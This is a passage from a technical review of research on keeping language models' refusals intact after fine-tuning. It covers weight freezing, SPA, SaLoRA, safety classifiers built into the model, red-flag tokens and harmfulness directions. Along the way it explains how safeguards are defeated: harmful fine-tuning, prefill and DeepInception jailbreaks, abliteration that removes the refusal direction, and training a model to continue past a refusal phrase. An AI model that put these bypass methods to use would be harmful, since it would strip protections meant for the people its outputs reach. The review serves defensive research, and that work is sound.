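After accounting for this, the two studies' results differ much less. In Wei and colleagues' mildest test, freezing 67% of the weights prevented 57% of the rise in attack success. On the same benchmark, Li and Kim's two versions prevented 46% and 63% of the rise for Llama-2 trained on Alpaca. Freezing seems to prevent roughly half of the damage when the training is mild, and much less when it is severe. Li and Kim's Mistral runs fit this pattern. Plain fine-tuning raised Mistral's attack success rate on AdvBench from 15% to 90% with Alpaca and to 97% with GSM8K, and freezing prevented only 21% to 38% of the rise. But the set-ups differ, and Mistral was less safe to begin with, so the severity of the training may not fully explain the pattern.

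Li and Kim prefer a different explanation. They point out that the earlier study called its components neurons but selected single weights, row by row within each layer, whereas they select whole neurons and channels across the entire model. This difference could matter because a neuron adds up many weighted inputs. If only some of those weights are frozen, fine-tuning can change what the neuron responds to by adjusting the others. Freezing all of them at least keeps the neuron's response to any given input the same. Neither team compared single weights with whole neurons under the same training conditions, so we don't know how much the difference matters.

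Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the frozen weights. A model's tendency to refuse is the sum of contributions from many units. Suppose the frozen units add 3 points in favour of refusing and the others add 1 point in favour of complying, so the model refuses. If fine-tuning raises the others' contribution to 5, the model complies, even though the frozen units still add 3 in favour of refusing. If this explanation is right, longer or harder training should overcome a given amount of freezing, and freezing more of the model should help because it leaves fewer units for fine-tuning to change. The results in the table match both predictions.

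They would also follow if the inputs to the frozen units drifted. The other units might still add only 1 point for complying, but the frozen ones, given unfamiliar inputs, might add only 0.5 for refusing. Recording the frozen units' activations on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two explanations. If the model complies even though the activations are unchanged, something has bypassed the frozen units. If the activations have changed, drift is at least part of the cause.

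Neither study reports that measurement. Li and Kim came closest when they scored every unit again after fine-tuning. When nothing was frozen, more than 65% of Llama-2's safety-critical units changed category during training on Dolly, and freezing reduced the movement from safety to utility. But a unit's score depends on how much its activation varies, which depends on its inputs, so a frozen unit can change category even though its weights stay the same. The analysis shows that units' roles shift during fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish a detour from drift.

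### Training only the weights that matter least to safety

A developer can also look for weights that can safely be updated for a new task. Li and Kim tried a version of this for general instruction-following. They trained an early Llama model on Alpaca while updating only the 20% of units that looked redundant. The model came close to full fine-tuning on most benchmarks, but scored 33.7% on MMLU, compared with 37.8% for full fine-tuning. They did not measure its safety.

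Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to safety in a method called Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA). They score each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\sigma(\theta_i)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} S(\theta)\right|.$$

$S(\theta)$ is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as rated by a judge model. Its gradient estimates how much that average would change if the weight moved slightly. The standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$, calculated from the existing model, is a proxy for how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight. A high score therefore means that a typical change to the weight would probably have a large effect on safety.

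A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, and gradients can't pass through that choice. The researchers therefore replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of all possible tokens and translate the blend into the judge's vocabulary. The judge, Llama Guard 3, returns the probability that the answer is safe, and the researchers compute how each model weight affects that probability by backpropagating through both models.

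To check the scores, they added random noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. It was 15.6% with noise in a random 1% of weights, and 37.6% with noise in the weights ranked highest by Wei and colleagues' score. In standard models, the most important weights were mainly in the middle attention layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward modules, the important weights were in those modules in the later layers.

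SPA trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and freezes the rest. The tests used three chat models, each fine-tuned separately on news classification, medical questions and school maths, with up to 4,000 examples per task. A control run also trained 10% of the weights, but chosen at random.

Across the nine combinations of model and task, the random-selection control raised the attack success rate on HarmBench by 8.8 to 11.4 points, while SPA raised it by 0.1 to 1.1 points. On WildJailbreak, whose requests disguise their harmful purpose, the increases were 15.3 to 17.8 points for the control and 1.7 to 2.0 points for SPA. The SPA increases on WildJailbreak are slightly above the 1% limit stated in the paper's abstract. SPA learned the tasks as well as the control did. Llama-3's score on school maths rose from 71.1% to 78.0% with SPA and 77.8% with the control.

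The earlier experiments lacked this control. Both runs froze the same amount of the model and reached similar accuracy, so the difference in safety must come from which weights they trained. The random run froze about 90% of the safety-critical weights along with 90% of everything else, and refusals still eroded. Training a small portion of a model is evidently enough to weaken its safety if that portion isn't chosen carefully.

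Qi and colleagues also report that SPA does better than a method based on safety neurons. But according to their appendix, that method trained the safety neurons and froze the rest, so the result doesn't show how SPA compares with freezing the safety neurons.

SPA has so far been tested only under fairly mild training, with harmless data, a low learning rate and runs of about 1,000 steps. The main results don't include ordinary full fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much safety the model would have lost without SPA. The scores are also based on the model before training. They estimate the effect of small changes to one weight at a time, and a weight that could at first be changed without harming safety may become important as the weights move. It isn't known whether the protection would hold under training as severe as Wei and colleagues'.

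SPA fits the idea of a safety component only loosely, because it protects nine-tenths of the model and singles out a small portion for the new task, not for safety. This resembles parameter isolation in continual learning, except that the new task's weights still feed into the rest of the model.

### Keeping updates out of safety directions

Fine-tuning can change a weight matrix without leaving any particular weight fixed, as long as the changes avoid certain directions. A direction here is a particular combination of a layer's outputs. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, apply this idea to the two thin matrices that LoRA trains, $B$ and $A$. For an input $x$, a SaLoRA layer computes

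$$h = W'x + CBAx, \qquad C = I - UU^\top.$$

$W'$ is the original matrix minus the starting value of $CBA$, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. The columns of $U$ are the 32 directions that account for most of the layer's output when the model processes harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The researchers calculate $U$ once, from about 300 such examples, and then train only $A$ and $B$.

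Multiplying by $C$ deletes the part of the adapter's output that lies along those directions. If a layer had two outputs and $U$ contained only the direction $(1, 0)$, an adapter output of $(3, 2)$ would become $(0, 2)$. The adapter could add nothing to the first output, however long training continued.

The guarantee covers the adapter in one layer, though, not the whole network. The adapter can still change the layer's output in all the other directions. The next layer multiplies that changed output by its own fixed matrix, which can shift the result along that layer's protected directions. The drift that affects frozen neurons is therefore still possible, so the evidence for SaLoRA has to come from experiments.

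The team fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers to AdvBench prompts. They compared SaLoRA with plain LoRA and Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA is an earlier method that projects a finished adapter onto directions derived from the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
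|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA kept the three Llama models close to their original level of safety. It made Mistral safer than before, which preserving existing behaviour would not explain. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features, making the safety features relatively stronger, but they did not test this. The test somewhat favours SaLoRA because the prompts used to calculate $U$ came from the same collection as those used to measure safety, although the two sets did not overlap.

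Restricting the adapter makes learning harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues solved this by starting the adapter from directions that matter for the new task. With this change, SaLoRA at rank 16 averaged 62.9% accuracy on eight commonsense tests, compared with 59.2% for LoRA, and 0.0% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 7.8% for LoRA.

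They also trained linear probes on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe answers from ordinary exchanges. The probes' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in every layer of the LoRA-tuned model but stayed about the same on the SaLoRA-tuned model. This is direct evidence that SaLoRA limits drift in the hidden states, at least along the directions these probes use. It doesn't prove that drift caused the loss of refusals, since the same adapter could have changed both the hidden states and the refusals.

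### Whether safety has directions of its own

Methods like these would work best if some directions served safety and nothing else. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none.

They first subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, $\Delta_A = W_A - W_0$. They used this difference to find the directions in which alignment had changed each weight matrix most. Earlier defences had treated such directions as a "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay within the subspace.

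The subspace captured about the same share of the harmful updates as of the maths updates, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful ones. But compared with random directions that retained the same amount of the update, the subspace's directions produced better maths when the model had trained on maths and more harmful answers when it had trained on harmful data. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour. Results were similar when the team replaced ordinary alignment with training on safe answers alone.

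A second experiment was closer to a real defence. The researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of one part harmful data to four parts maths, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update by deleting everything inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Deleting the supposed safety directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random ones and lowered accuracy more, so the filter could not separate the harmful part of the update from the useful part.

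The team then asked whether a safety subspace might exist somewhere else. They took the main directions of two updates, $V$ and $W$, as the columns of matrices $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, and measured their overlap by

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so they might be expected to share the most. Instead, the largest overlap was between the harmful update and the maths update.

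These results weaken the case for Safe LoRA more than the case for SaLoRA. Safe LoRA derives its directions from the difference between a chat model and its base model, which is the kind of subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested, whereas SaLoRA derives its directions from a layer's outputs on harmful prompts. Safe LoRA also removes part of a finished update, which discards whatever the model had learned there. SaLoRA applies its restriction from the start of training, so the optimiser can still find another way to learn the task. SaLoRA's good accuracy on the commonsense tests suggests that it often does. Blocking a direction can therefore be useful even if that direction isn't reserved for safety.

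Ponkshe and colleagues ran the same kind of overlap test on hidden states. Harmful and harmless prompts shared many of their main directions, and in some models a set of harmful prompts overlapped more with harmless prompts than with another harmful set. This is compatible with the success of linear probes, which can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when their main directions overlap. Suppose two harmless texts have hidden states $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$, and two harmful ones have $(10, -1)$ and $(-10, -1)$. Both pairs vary mainly along the first coordinate, so their main directions overlap completely, but a probe that reads the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

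A similar distinction helps reconcile the overlap results with the pruning studies, which found that deleting a few per cent of a model's weights or units can destroy its refusals. Pruning identifies the parts necessary for refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied the directions in which training changes the weights most. A few important weights scattered across a matrix may not align with its largest directions of change, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals by changing other weights while leaving the important ones intact.

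The pruning studies found that safety and general ability overlap heavily. Wei and colleagues had to exclude the weights that also served general ability before they could isolate a small safety-critical set, and Li and Kim placed most units in the mixed group. All these results are consistent with refusal depending on a small part of the model that ordinary tasks mostly don't need, and a much larger part that both use. A developer can freeze the small part with little downside. The larger part is harder to protect because a new task may need to change it, although SPA's results suggest that a model can often learn undemanding tasks without doing so.

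## Building a safety token or safety bit into the model

A developer can add a part dedicated to safety and train the model to use it, rather than search a finished model for the units that carry safety. An early example, *Refusal Tokens* (2024), trains a model to begin each refusal with a special "refuse" token and every other answer with a "respond" token. A refuse token at the start of an answer then makes a refusal very likely, but the paper notes that this link is "not guaranteed", since the model has only learned it from examples.

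Two later designs add a classifier that detects harmful requests, and make the model's answer depend on the classifier's output. Both resist most jailbreaks well. Neither team tested its model after further fine-tuning.

### A classification token at the start of the input

*Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) starts from the same idea as their work on frozen units, that refusing is essentially a yes-or-no decision. Li and Kim argue that ordinary safety training dilutes this decision with other aims, such as tone and phrasing.

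Their remedy comes from BERT, an older language model suited to classification. They put an extra token, called CLS, at the beginning of every input. A small classification head takes the CLS token's output and returns the probability $p$ that the text is safe. The separate token means that no single hidden state has to serve both for predicting the next word and for judging safety. (*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead probes tokens that already mark the start of the assistant's turn.)

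In a language model, each token's hidden state draws on those of other tokens through *attention*, and a developer can block particular connections. During pretraining, CLS can draw on every other token, but none of them can draw on it. During supervised fine-tuning, CLS draws only on the request. The request's tokens still can't draw on CLS, but the answer's tokens can, which lets the classifier's information reach the answer.

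Both stages minimise a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{cls}}, \qquad L_{\text{cls}} = -\left[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right].$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, and $y$ is 1 for safe text and 0 for harmful text. Li and Kim set $\lambda$ to 0.01 in pretraining and to 0.1 or 0.01 in fine-tuning. A classifier at chance has $p = 0.5$ and a loss of about 0.69, which adds about 0.007 to the total when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The small weight keeps the classification task from dominating training.

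They gave the Llama-2-7B base model three more passes of pretraining on Wikipedia, using safety labels from a version of Meta's Llama Guard. They then fine-tuned it on 29,600 requests, half of them harmful and answered with a refusal and the reason for it. They also added the token to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model. Leaving out the Wikipedia stage raised the attack success rate only slightly.

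### From verdict to refusal

Some requests look harmless until the model starts answering, so the system recomputes the CLS verdict during generation. If the first verdict was "harmful", CLS uses the request and the first ten tokens of the answer. If it was "safe", CLS uses only the latest ten tokens. If the verdict switches from safe to harmful partway through, CLS uses the text from ten tokens before the switch to ten tokens after it, so that a single alarming word doesn't determine the verdict. Checking often at first and then progressively less often worked about as well as checking at every step, and added less than 20% overhead.

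Li and Kim describe three ways for the verdict to affect the output:

- **Attention alone.** The system ignores the predicted label, and the classifier can influence the answer only through the answer's attention to CLS.
- **Immediate termination.** The system stops at the first harmful verdict and returns a fixed refusal.
- **Strategic decoding.** The system inserts the words "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model continues from there. If the first verdict was safe, the system waits for a set number of harmful verdicts in a row, at most three in the main experiments.

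They chose the third option because they consider attention alone too subtle to rely on, and immediate termination too likely to cut off harmless conversations without an explanation.

The table shows attack success rates for four versions of Llama-2-7B. The first received ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data as the CLS model. The second received further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The third is Meta's chat model. DeepInception is a jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside nested stories.

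| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With DPO | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, plain requests | 3.3% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| HEx-PHI, answer begun with agreement | 92.7% | 21.5% | 60.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench, GCG | 41.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench, DeepInception | 38.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| AdvBench, varied sampling settings | 89.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 0.0% |

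The CLS model's advantage is clearest when an attacker starts the answer with words such as "Sure, here is". Trained-in safety is weak against this attack because it depends heavily on the first few tokens, while the classifier can still flag the answer later. DPO did as well or slightly better on the last two tests, so a separate classifier isn't the only way to stop those attacks.

The 2.0% for DeepInception may also depend on a strict setting. In the appendix, the rate is 2% when one harmful verdict triggers a refusal and 6% when it takes three.

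Adding CLS to Mistral cut its attack success rate on plain HEx-PHI requests from 49.7% to 1.2%. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 59.1% to 58.2%.

Li and Kim also ran the CLS version of Llama without the CLS token. Its attack success rate on plain requests was 1.2% on AdvBench and 3.0% on HEx-PHI, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The model therefore has ordinary trained-in refusals, and the classifier adds to the protection they provide. They did not repeat this test with jailbreaks, against which ordinary fine-tuning had been much weaker.

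### A safety bit halfway through the network

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, reduce the verdict to a single bit. They split Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into a lower and an upper half and insert a new module between them. An encoder in this module takes the hidden states $h$ from the lower half and computes a safety score $z_0$ for each token of the prompt. Ordinary layers let a token draw only on earlier tokens, but this encoder lets it draw on the whole prompt. The safety bit is

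$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_0 > 0 \quad \text{(help)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \quad \text{(refuse)}. \end{cases}$$

The module combines $s$ with several other bits, $u$, and converts the resulting code into a vector $r$ at each position. An added attention layer then computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(hW_Q)(rW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) rW_V,$$

where the $W$ matrices are trained weights and $d$ is the size of the vectors. This layer makes the input to the upper half depend on the bit. The system sets $s$ once, from either the last token's score or the average over the prompt, and keeps it fixed for the whole answer. Unlike the CLS design, it has no second chance if an answer turns harmful later.

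The system draws the extra bits at random when the model writes an answer, although Feng and colleagues call the module an *information bottleneck* and describe these bits as carrying the meaning needed for the answer. In their tests, changing the bits altered the wording of open-ended answers, but a question about the capital of France got the same answer every time. The content of the request must therefore reach the upper half through $h$, alongside the code.

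Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze the original model and train the encoder and its output layer to classify 36,000 prompts. The safe half are everyday instructions, and the unsafe half come from a collection of prompts that had drawn harmful answers from other models.

In the second stage, they freeze the lower half and the classifier, then train the rest of the new module along with LoRA matrices in the upper half. Each of 9,000 ordinary prompts appears twice, once with a helpful answer and $s = 1$, and once with a stock refusal and $s = 0$. For example, a question about the benefits of data visualisation tools is paired with a useful answer in one copy and "This is something I cannot assist with" in the other. Because the prompts are identical, the model can determine which answer to give only from the bit.

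XSTest measures how well the resulting model refuses unsafe prompts and answers safe ones. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain sensitive words or topics.

| Version | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the helpful answers only | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0.0% | 100.0% |
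| Bit set by the classifier, last token | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit set by the classifier, average | 32.4% | 99.5% |

The first two manual settings show that the upper half has learned to follow the bit. The weak part is the classifier, which rejects about two-thirds of the safe prompts, including "How can I kill a Python process?" It had separated safe from unsafe prompts perfectly on held-out data from its training sources, but the safe prompts in those sources were everyday instructions, which rarely sound dangerous, so it could do well by reacting to alarming words.

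This caution also helps explain the low attack success rates. Across three sets of harmful questions and four ways of asking them, Safe Transformer averaged about 2.2%, compared with 24.1% for the original model and 16.6% for the fine-tuned one. On two of the sets, its rate never exceeded 0.73%. On AdversarialQA with extra text appended to the question, however, its rate was 18.6% to 20.4%, worse than the fine-tuned model's 5.8%. The attack results alone make Safe Transformer look better than it is, because a model that refused everything would score zero on all of these tests. XSTest is deliberately difficult, though, so the false-refusal rate in everyday use would probably be lower than two-thirds.

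The new module also lowered the model's accuracy on school maths from 36.1% to 24.0% and its MMLU score from 46.2% to 41.7%. Feng and colleagues attribute the maths loss partly to the lack of maths in the training data. They tested the design only on this one-billion-parameter model, so it isn't known how it would work at larger sizes.

### What fine-tuning could change

Li and Kim list fine-tuning among the weaknesses of existing safety training, but neither they nor Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on a new task and measured its safety again. Resisting jailbreak prompts does not show that a design would survive fine-tuning, because a jailbreak changes the text that goes into the classifier, while fine-tuning can change the classifier's inputs, the classifier itself and the layers that respond to it. Until someone runs the test, the likely effects can only be inferred from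 how each design works.

The CLS head uses the output of the final layer, so training any layer of the model, even with LoRA, can shift its input. An experiment with the classification threshold gives some idea of how much this could matter. The CLS system normally classifies text as harmful if the probability of safety, $p$, is below 0.5, and during DeepInception attacks $p$ is often close to 0.5. When Li and Kim lowered the threshold to 0.4, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 14%, and at 0.1 it reached 66%.

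If fine-tuning raised all the scores and the threshold stayed at 0.5, the verdicts would change as if the threshold had been lowered. On the scale $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, a rise of about 0.4 is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.4, and a rise of 2.2 is equivalent to lowering it to 0.1. Plain harmful requests usually get a $p$ close to zero, so it should take a larger shift to change their verdicts. Fine-tuning might therefore weaken the classifier against disguised requests well before a test with plain ones showed any problem.

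Safe Transformer's classifier depends only on the lower half of the model. If a provider froze that half and the encoder, and let customers train only the upper half, the classifier's verdict on any given prompt would not change, as in the frozen column of a progressive network. The second stage of Safe Transformer's training already works this way. The CLS design does not allow this, because freezing everything that feeds its classifier would mean freezing the whole model. However, customers could use only half the layers to learn their task, and training the lower half would remove the guarantee that verdicts stay the same.

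The classifiers' own weights are easier to protect. If a customer trains only on $L_{\text{text}}$, the CLS head receives no gradient, because its output isn't used to predict the answer. But if the provider keeps $L_{\text{cls}}$ in the training and labels all of the customer's harmless examples as safe, the head could learn to call everything safe. Safe Transformer protects the classifier's weights by freezing the encoder and its output layer.

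Even if the classifier stays intact, the later layers must still use its output, and harmless data provide little training for this. If nearly every training prompt has $s = 1$, these layers could stop responding to the bit without any rise in the loss, just as ordinary models can stop refusing.

False alarms could make this worse. Suppose a customer is training a coding assistant on data that pair the question about killing a Python process with a helpful answer. The classifier sets $s = 0$, so this example teaches the model to help when the bit calls for a refusal. The classifier often misjudges safe prompts that sound dangerous, so data from fields such as medicine or computer security might contain many such examples. The provider could set the bit to 1 by hand during the customer's training, but the model would then get no practice at refusing. Mixing in some of the original paired examples,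 as in replay, would be more promising.

The upper half can also ignore the bit. With $s$ set to 1, the model still refused 39% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, so information about harm evidently reaches the upper layers by another route. Fine-tuning could make the model rely more on that route, or make it answer regardless of the bit. The second training stage also used only twelve stock refusals. Huang and colleagues found that safety training with such narrow data wears off faster, though they tested models without a safety bit.

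### Learned obedience and coded enforcement

In *learned obedience*, the model's weights turn a verdict into a refusal. Safe Transformer works this way, as does the CLS design when it uses attention alone. In *coded enforcement*, such as immediate termination, a program outside the weights checks the verdict and withholds the answer if the verdict is unsafe. Fine-tuning can weaken learned obedience, but it cannot change a program outside the weights, so a system with coded enforcement can fail only if the verdict is wrong or someone removes the program.

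Safe Transformer could also enforce its safety bit in code, with the provider's software returning a fixed refusal whenever $s = 0$ instead of running the upper half of the model. If the lower half and the encoder were also frozen, a customer using the provider's service could not change the verdict or the response to it. In the published model, this would cause no extra refusals on XSTest, since the model already refused every prompt when the bit was 0. Nobody has tested this combination, and it would keep all the classifier's mistakes, including the unsafe prompts it lets through.

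Strategic decoding combines the two kinds of enforcement, since the program inserts the refusal phrase and the model writes what comes next. This may work even after fine-tuning has weakened the model's own refusals, because a similar opening phrase prevented nearly all harmful answers from a base model that had never learned to refuse. A hostile customer could still train the model to follow the refusal phrase with a harmful answer.

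In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing coded enforcement after fine-tuning. They train a model to produce a special *red flag token* whenever it is writing something harmful. The training inserts this token at a random point in harmful answers and penalises other changes to the model's output, so the model learns to flag an answer without learning to refuse. The provider's software checks the token's probability as the model writes and blocks the answer if the probability passes a threshold, which was 0.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

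The researchers stored this training in a set of LoRA matrices. They then fine-tuned the ordinary Llama model on about 100 harmful examples and added the matrices. The combined model could still flag harmful answers, though a threshold that caught more of them also raised more false alarms. A version trained to put the token only at the start of an answer did much worse. In a separate test, adding the matrices to a model fine-tuned on school maths barely changed its accuracy, which was 62.2% with them and 61.0% without.

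These results show that a safety component can still work on a host model that has changed since the component was trained. But the LoRA matrices weren't part of the model during the fine-tuning attack, so the experiment measured recovery afterwards, not whether the component would have survived the attack.

A coded rule also depends on the model continuing to produce the signal. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this by removing the refusal direction from the hidden states. The Llama model still produced the red flag token, but the attack succeeded on Mistral and Phi-3.5. The researchers do not recommend using the token for models with public weights, because an attacker can use a harmful answer even if the model has flagged it.

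## Why a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing

A developer has to train a red flag token into a model, but an ordinary chat model's hidden states already differ between harmful and harmless requests. This difference often remains after the model stops refusing, so a separate classifier that detects it might keep working when the safety trained into the model has failed.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

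Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing. They suspected that the refusal forms at these tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

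To check, they recorded hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the full prompt. They used plain requests, without jailbreaks. The harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and the harmless requests that it answered formed another. The informative cases were the model's mistakes: harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. For a mistake with hidden state $h$, they computed

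$$\cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a positive result means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the request, requests that the model handled wrongly tended to group by content. A harmful request was closer to the harmful cluster even if the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by the model's behaviour, so the same request was closer to the harmless requests that the model had answered. Of the nearby tokens the team checked, the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by content in every model.

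The researchers point out that the clusters alone don't rule out another explanation. Both positions might encode harmfulness, and the model's assessment might have got worse by the end of the prompt. To rule this out, they had to alter the hidden states and see how the answers changed.

### Steering one signal without the other

The team calculated a *harmfulness direction* by taking the average hidden state at the last token of harmful requests and subtracting the same average for harmless ones. They took a *refusal direction* from the last token of the prompt. According to the team's conference slides, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2, so they were nearly perpendicular. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.16, for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

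Adding either direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals could not show whether the directions did different things. The researchers therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmful request, the correct answer was now a word of agreement. The slides give these examples:

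| Request | Unchanged model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer both ways, as expected if it affects how the model judges the request. The refusal direction produced "No" even for the bomb request, where "No" would mean the request was harmless. It seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever the question.

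That makes the cake result for the refusal direction weaker evidence than it seems. The model may have kept answering "No" because its assessment hadn't changed, or because the refusal direction makes the word "No" more likely. A reader of the team's LessWrong post made the related objection that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may simply elicit refusal words. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because that direction made the model say "Certainly", which a refusal direction would be unlikely to do.

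### What adversarial fine-tuning changed

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. According to the project's web page, the internal refusal signal also changed little, which is surprising because the models' behaviour had reversed. This would fit Guo and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning overrides the refusal signal without erasing it.

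Refusal directions are fairly consistent across topics, while harmfulness directions vary by category of risk. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on one kind of harmful content could therefore weaken refusals in general without disturbing how the model represents other kinds of harm, but they have not tested this explanation.

*Latent Guard* is a classifier built on the harmfulness signal. It classifies a request by the cluster its hidden state falls into, and the surrounding software can then cut off the answer. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with arguments for answering it, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. The paper describes Latent Guard as robust to fine-tuning attacks because the signal it reads survives them.

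A jailbreak can weaken the harmfulness signal too. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, only some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while leaving the harmfulness score high. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the answer begins. Latent Guard can therefore miss a disguised request even on a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

### Detecting harm in models that cannot refuse

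If the harmfulness signal depended on the refusal mechanism, removing that mechanism should make harmful requests harder to detect. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this on *abliterated* models, which other people had edited to stop refusing. The edit replaces each weight matrix $W$ that contributes to the hidden states with

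$$W' = W - rr^\top W,$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. No layer can then add anything to the hidden state along $r$.

The study covered a base model, a chat model and an abliterated model from each of four families, all with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a linear probe to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. He first had to strip the final punctuation, because all the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones didn't. A classifier that checked only for a final full stop scored an AUROC above 0.99.

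The table gives each probe's AUROC, followed by the share of harmful prompts it caught with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

| Family | Base | Chat | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987, 83.6% | 0.988, 83.4% | 0.981, 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987, 84.0% | 0.979, 79.4% | 0.974, 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980, 81.9% | 0.988, 85.7% | 0.991, 89.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970, 71.3% | 0.981, 76.6% | 0.980, 74.2% |

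Removing refusal hardly affected AUROC. The reported difference from the chat models, within 0.003, holds for the average, but the gap for Qwen2.5 is 0.007. That model's detection rate also fell by 11.6 points, though this may be noise, since the 95% interval for the reduced rate runs from 45.5% to 84.0%. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an earlier paper by Llorente-Saguer, found gaps of 0.005 or less in two small Qwen models with a method that needs no harmful examples.

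The results from the base models may be more relevant to fine-tuning. These models had no safety training, yet probes detected harm in them about as well as in the chat models. The signal must therefore come largely from pretraining, which includes a lot of text about harmful things. Several studies suggest that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If so, it could remove the refusals added by safety training but leave the signal. This is an inference, since Llorente-Saguer did no fine-tuning, and abliteration is a much narrower change than training on new data.

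However, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues found that specialising guard models on harmless data could destroy the internal separation between harmful and harmless text. Llorente-Saguer fitted a new probe to each model, so the results show that the information is present but not that an old probe would find it. A probe direction from a chat model transferred well to its abliterated version, but the direction from Gemma-3's base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts on the chat model at the same false-alarm rate.

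A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the direction the probe reads. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared a harm direction drawn from all the tokens with the refusal direction at the last token. The two were about 73 degrees apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. He concludes that each way of reading the hidden states yields its own direction, and that none of these is necessarily the feature the model computes with. The steering experiments are better evidence that the model uses some kind of harmfulness signal.

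### A high AUROC can hide missed requests

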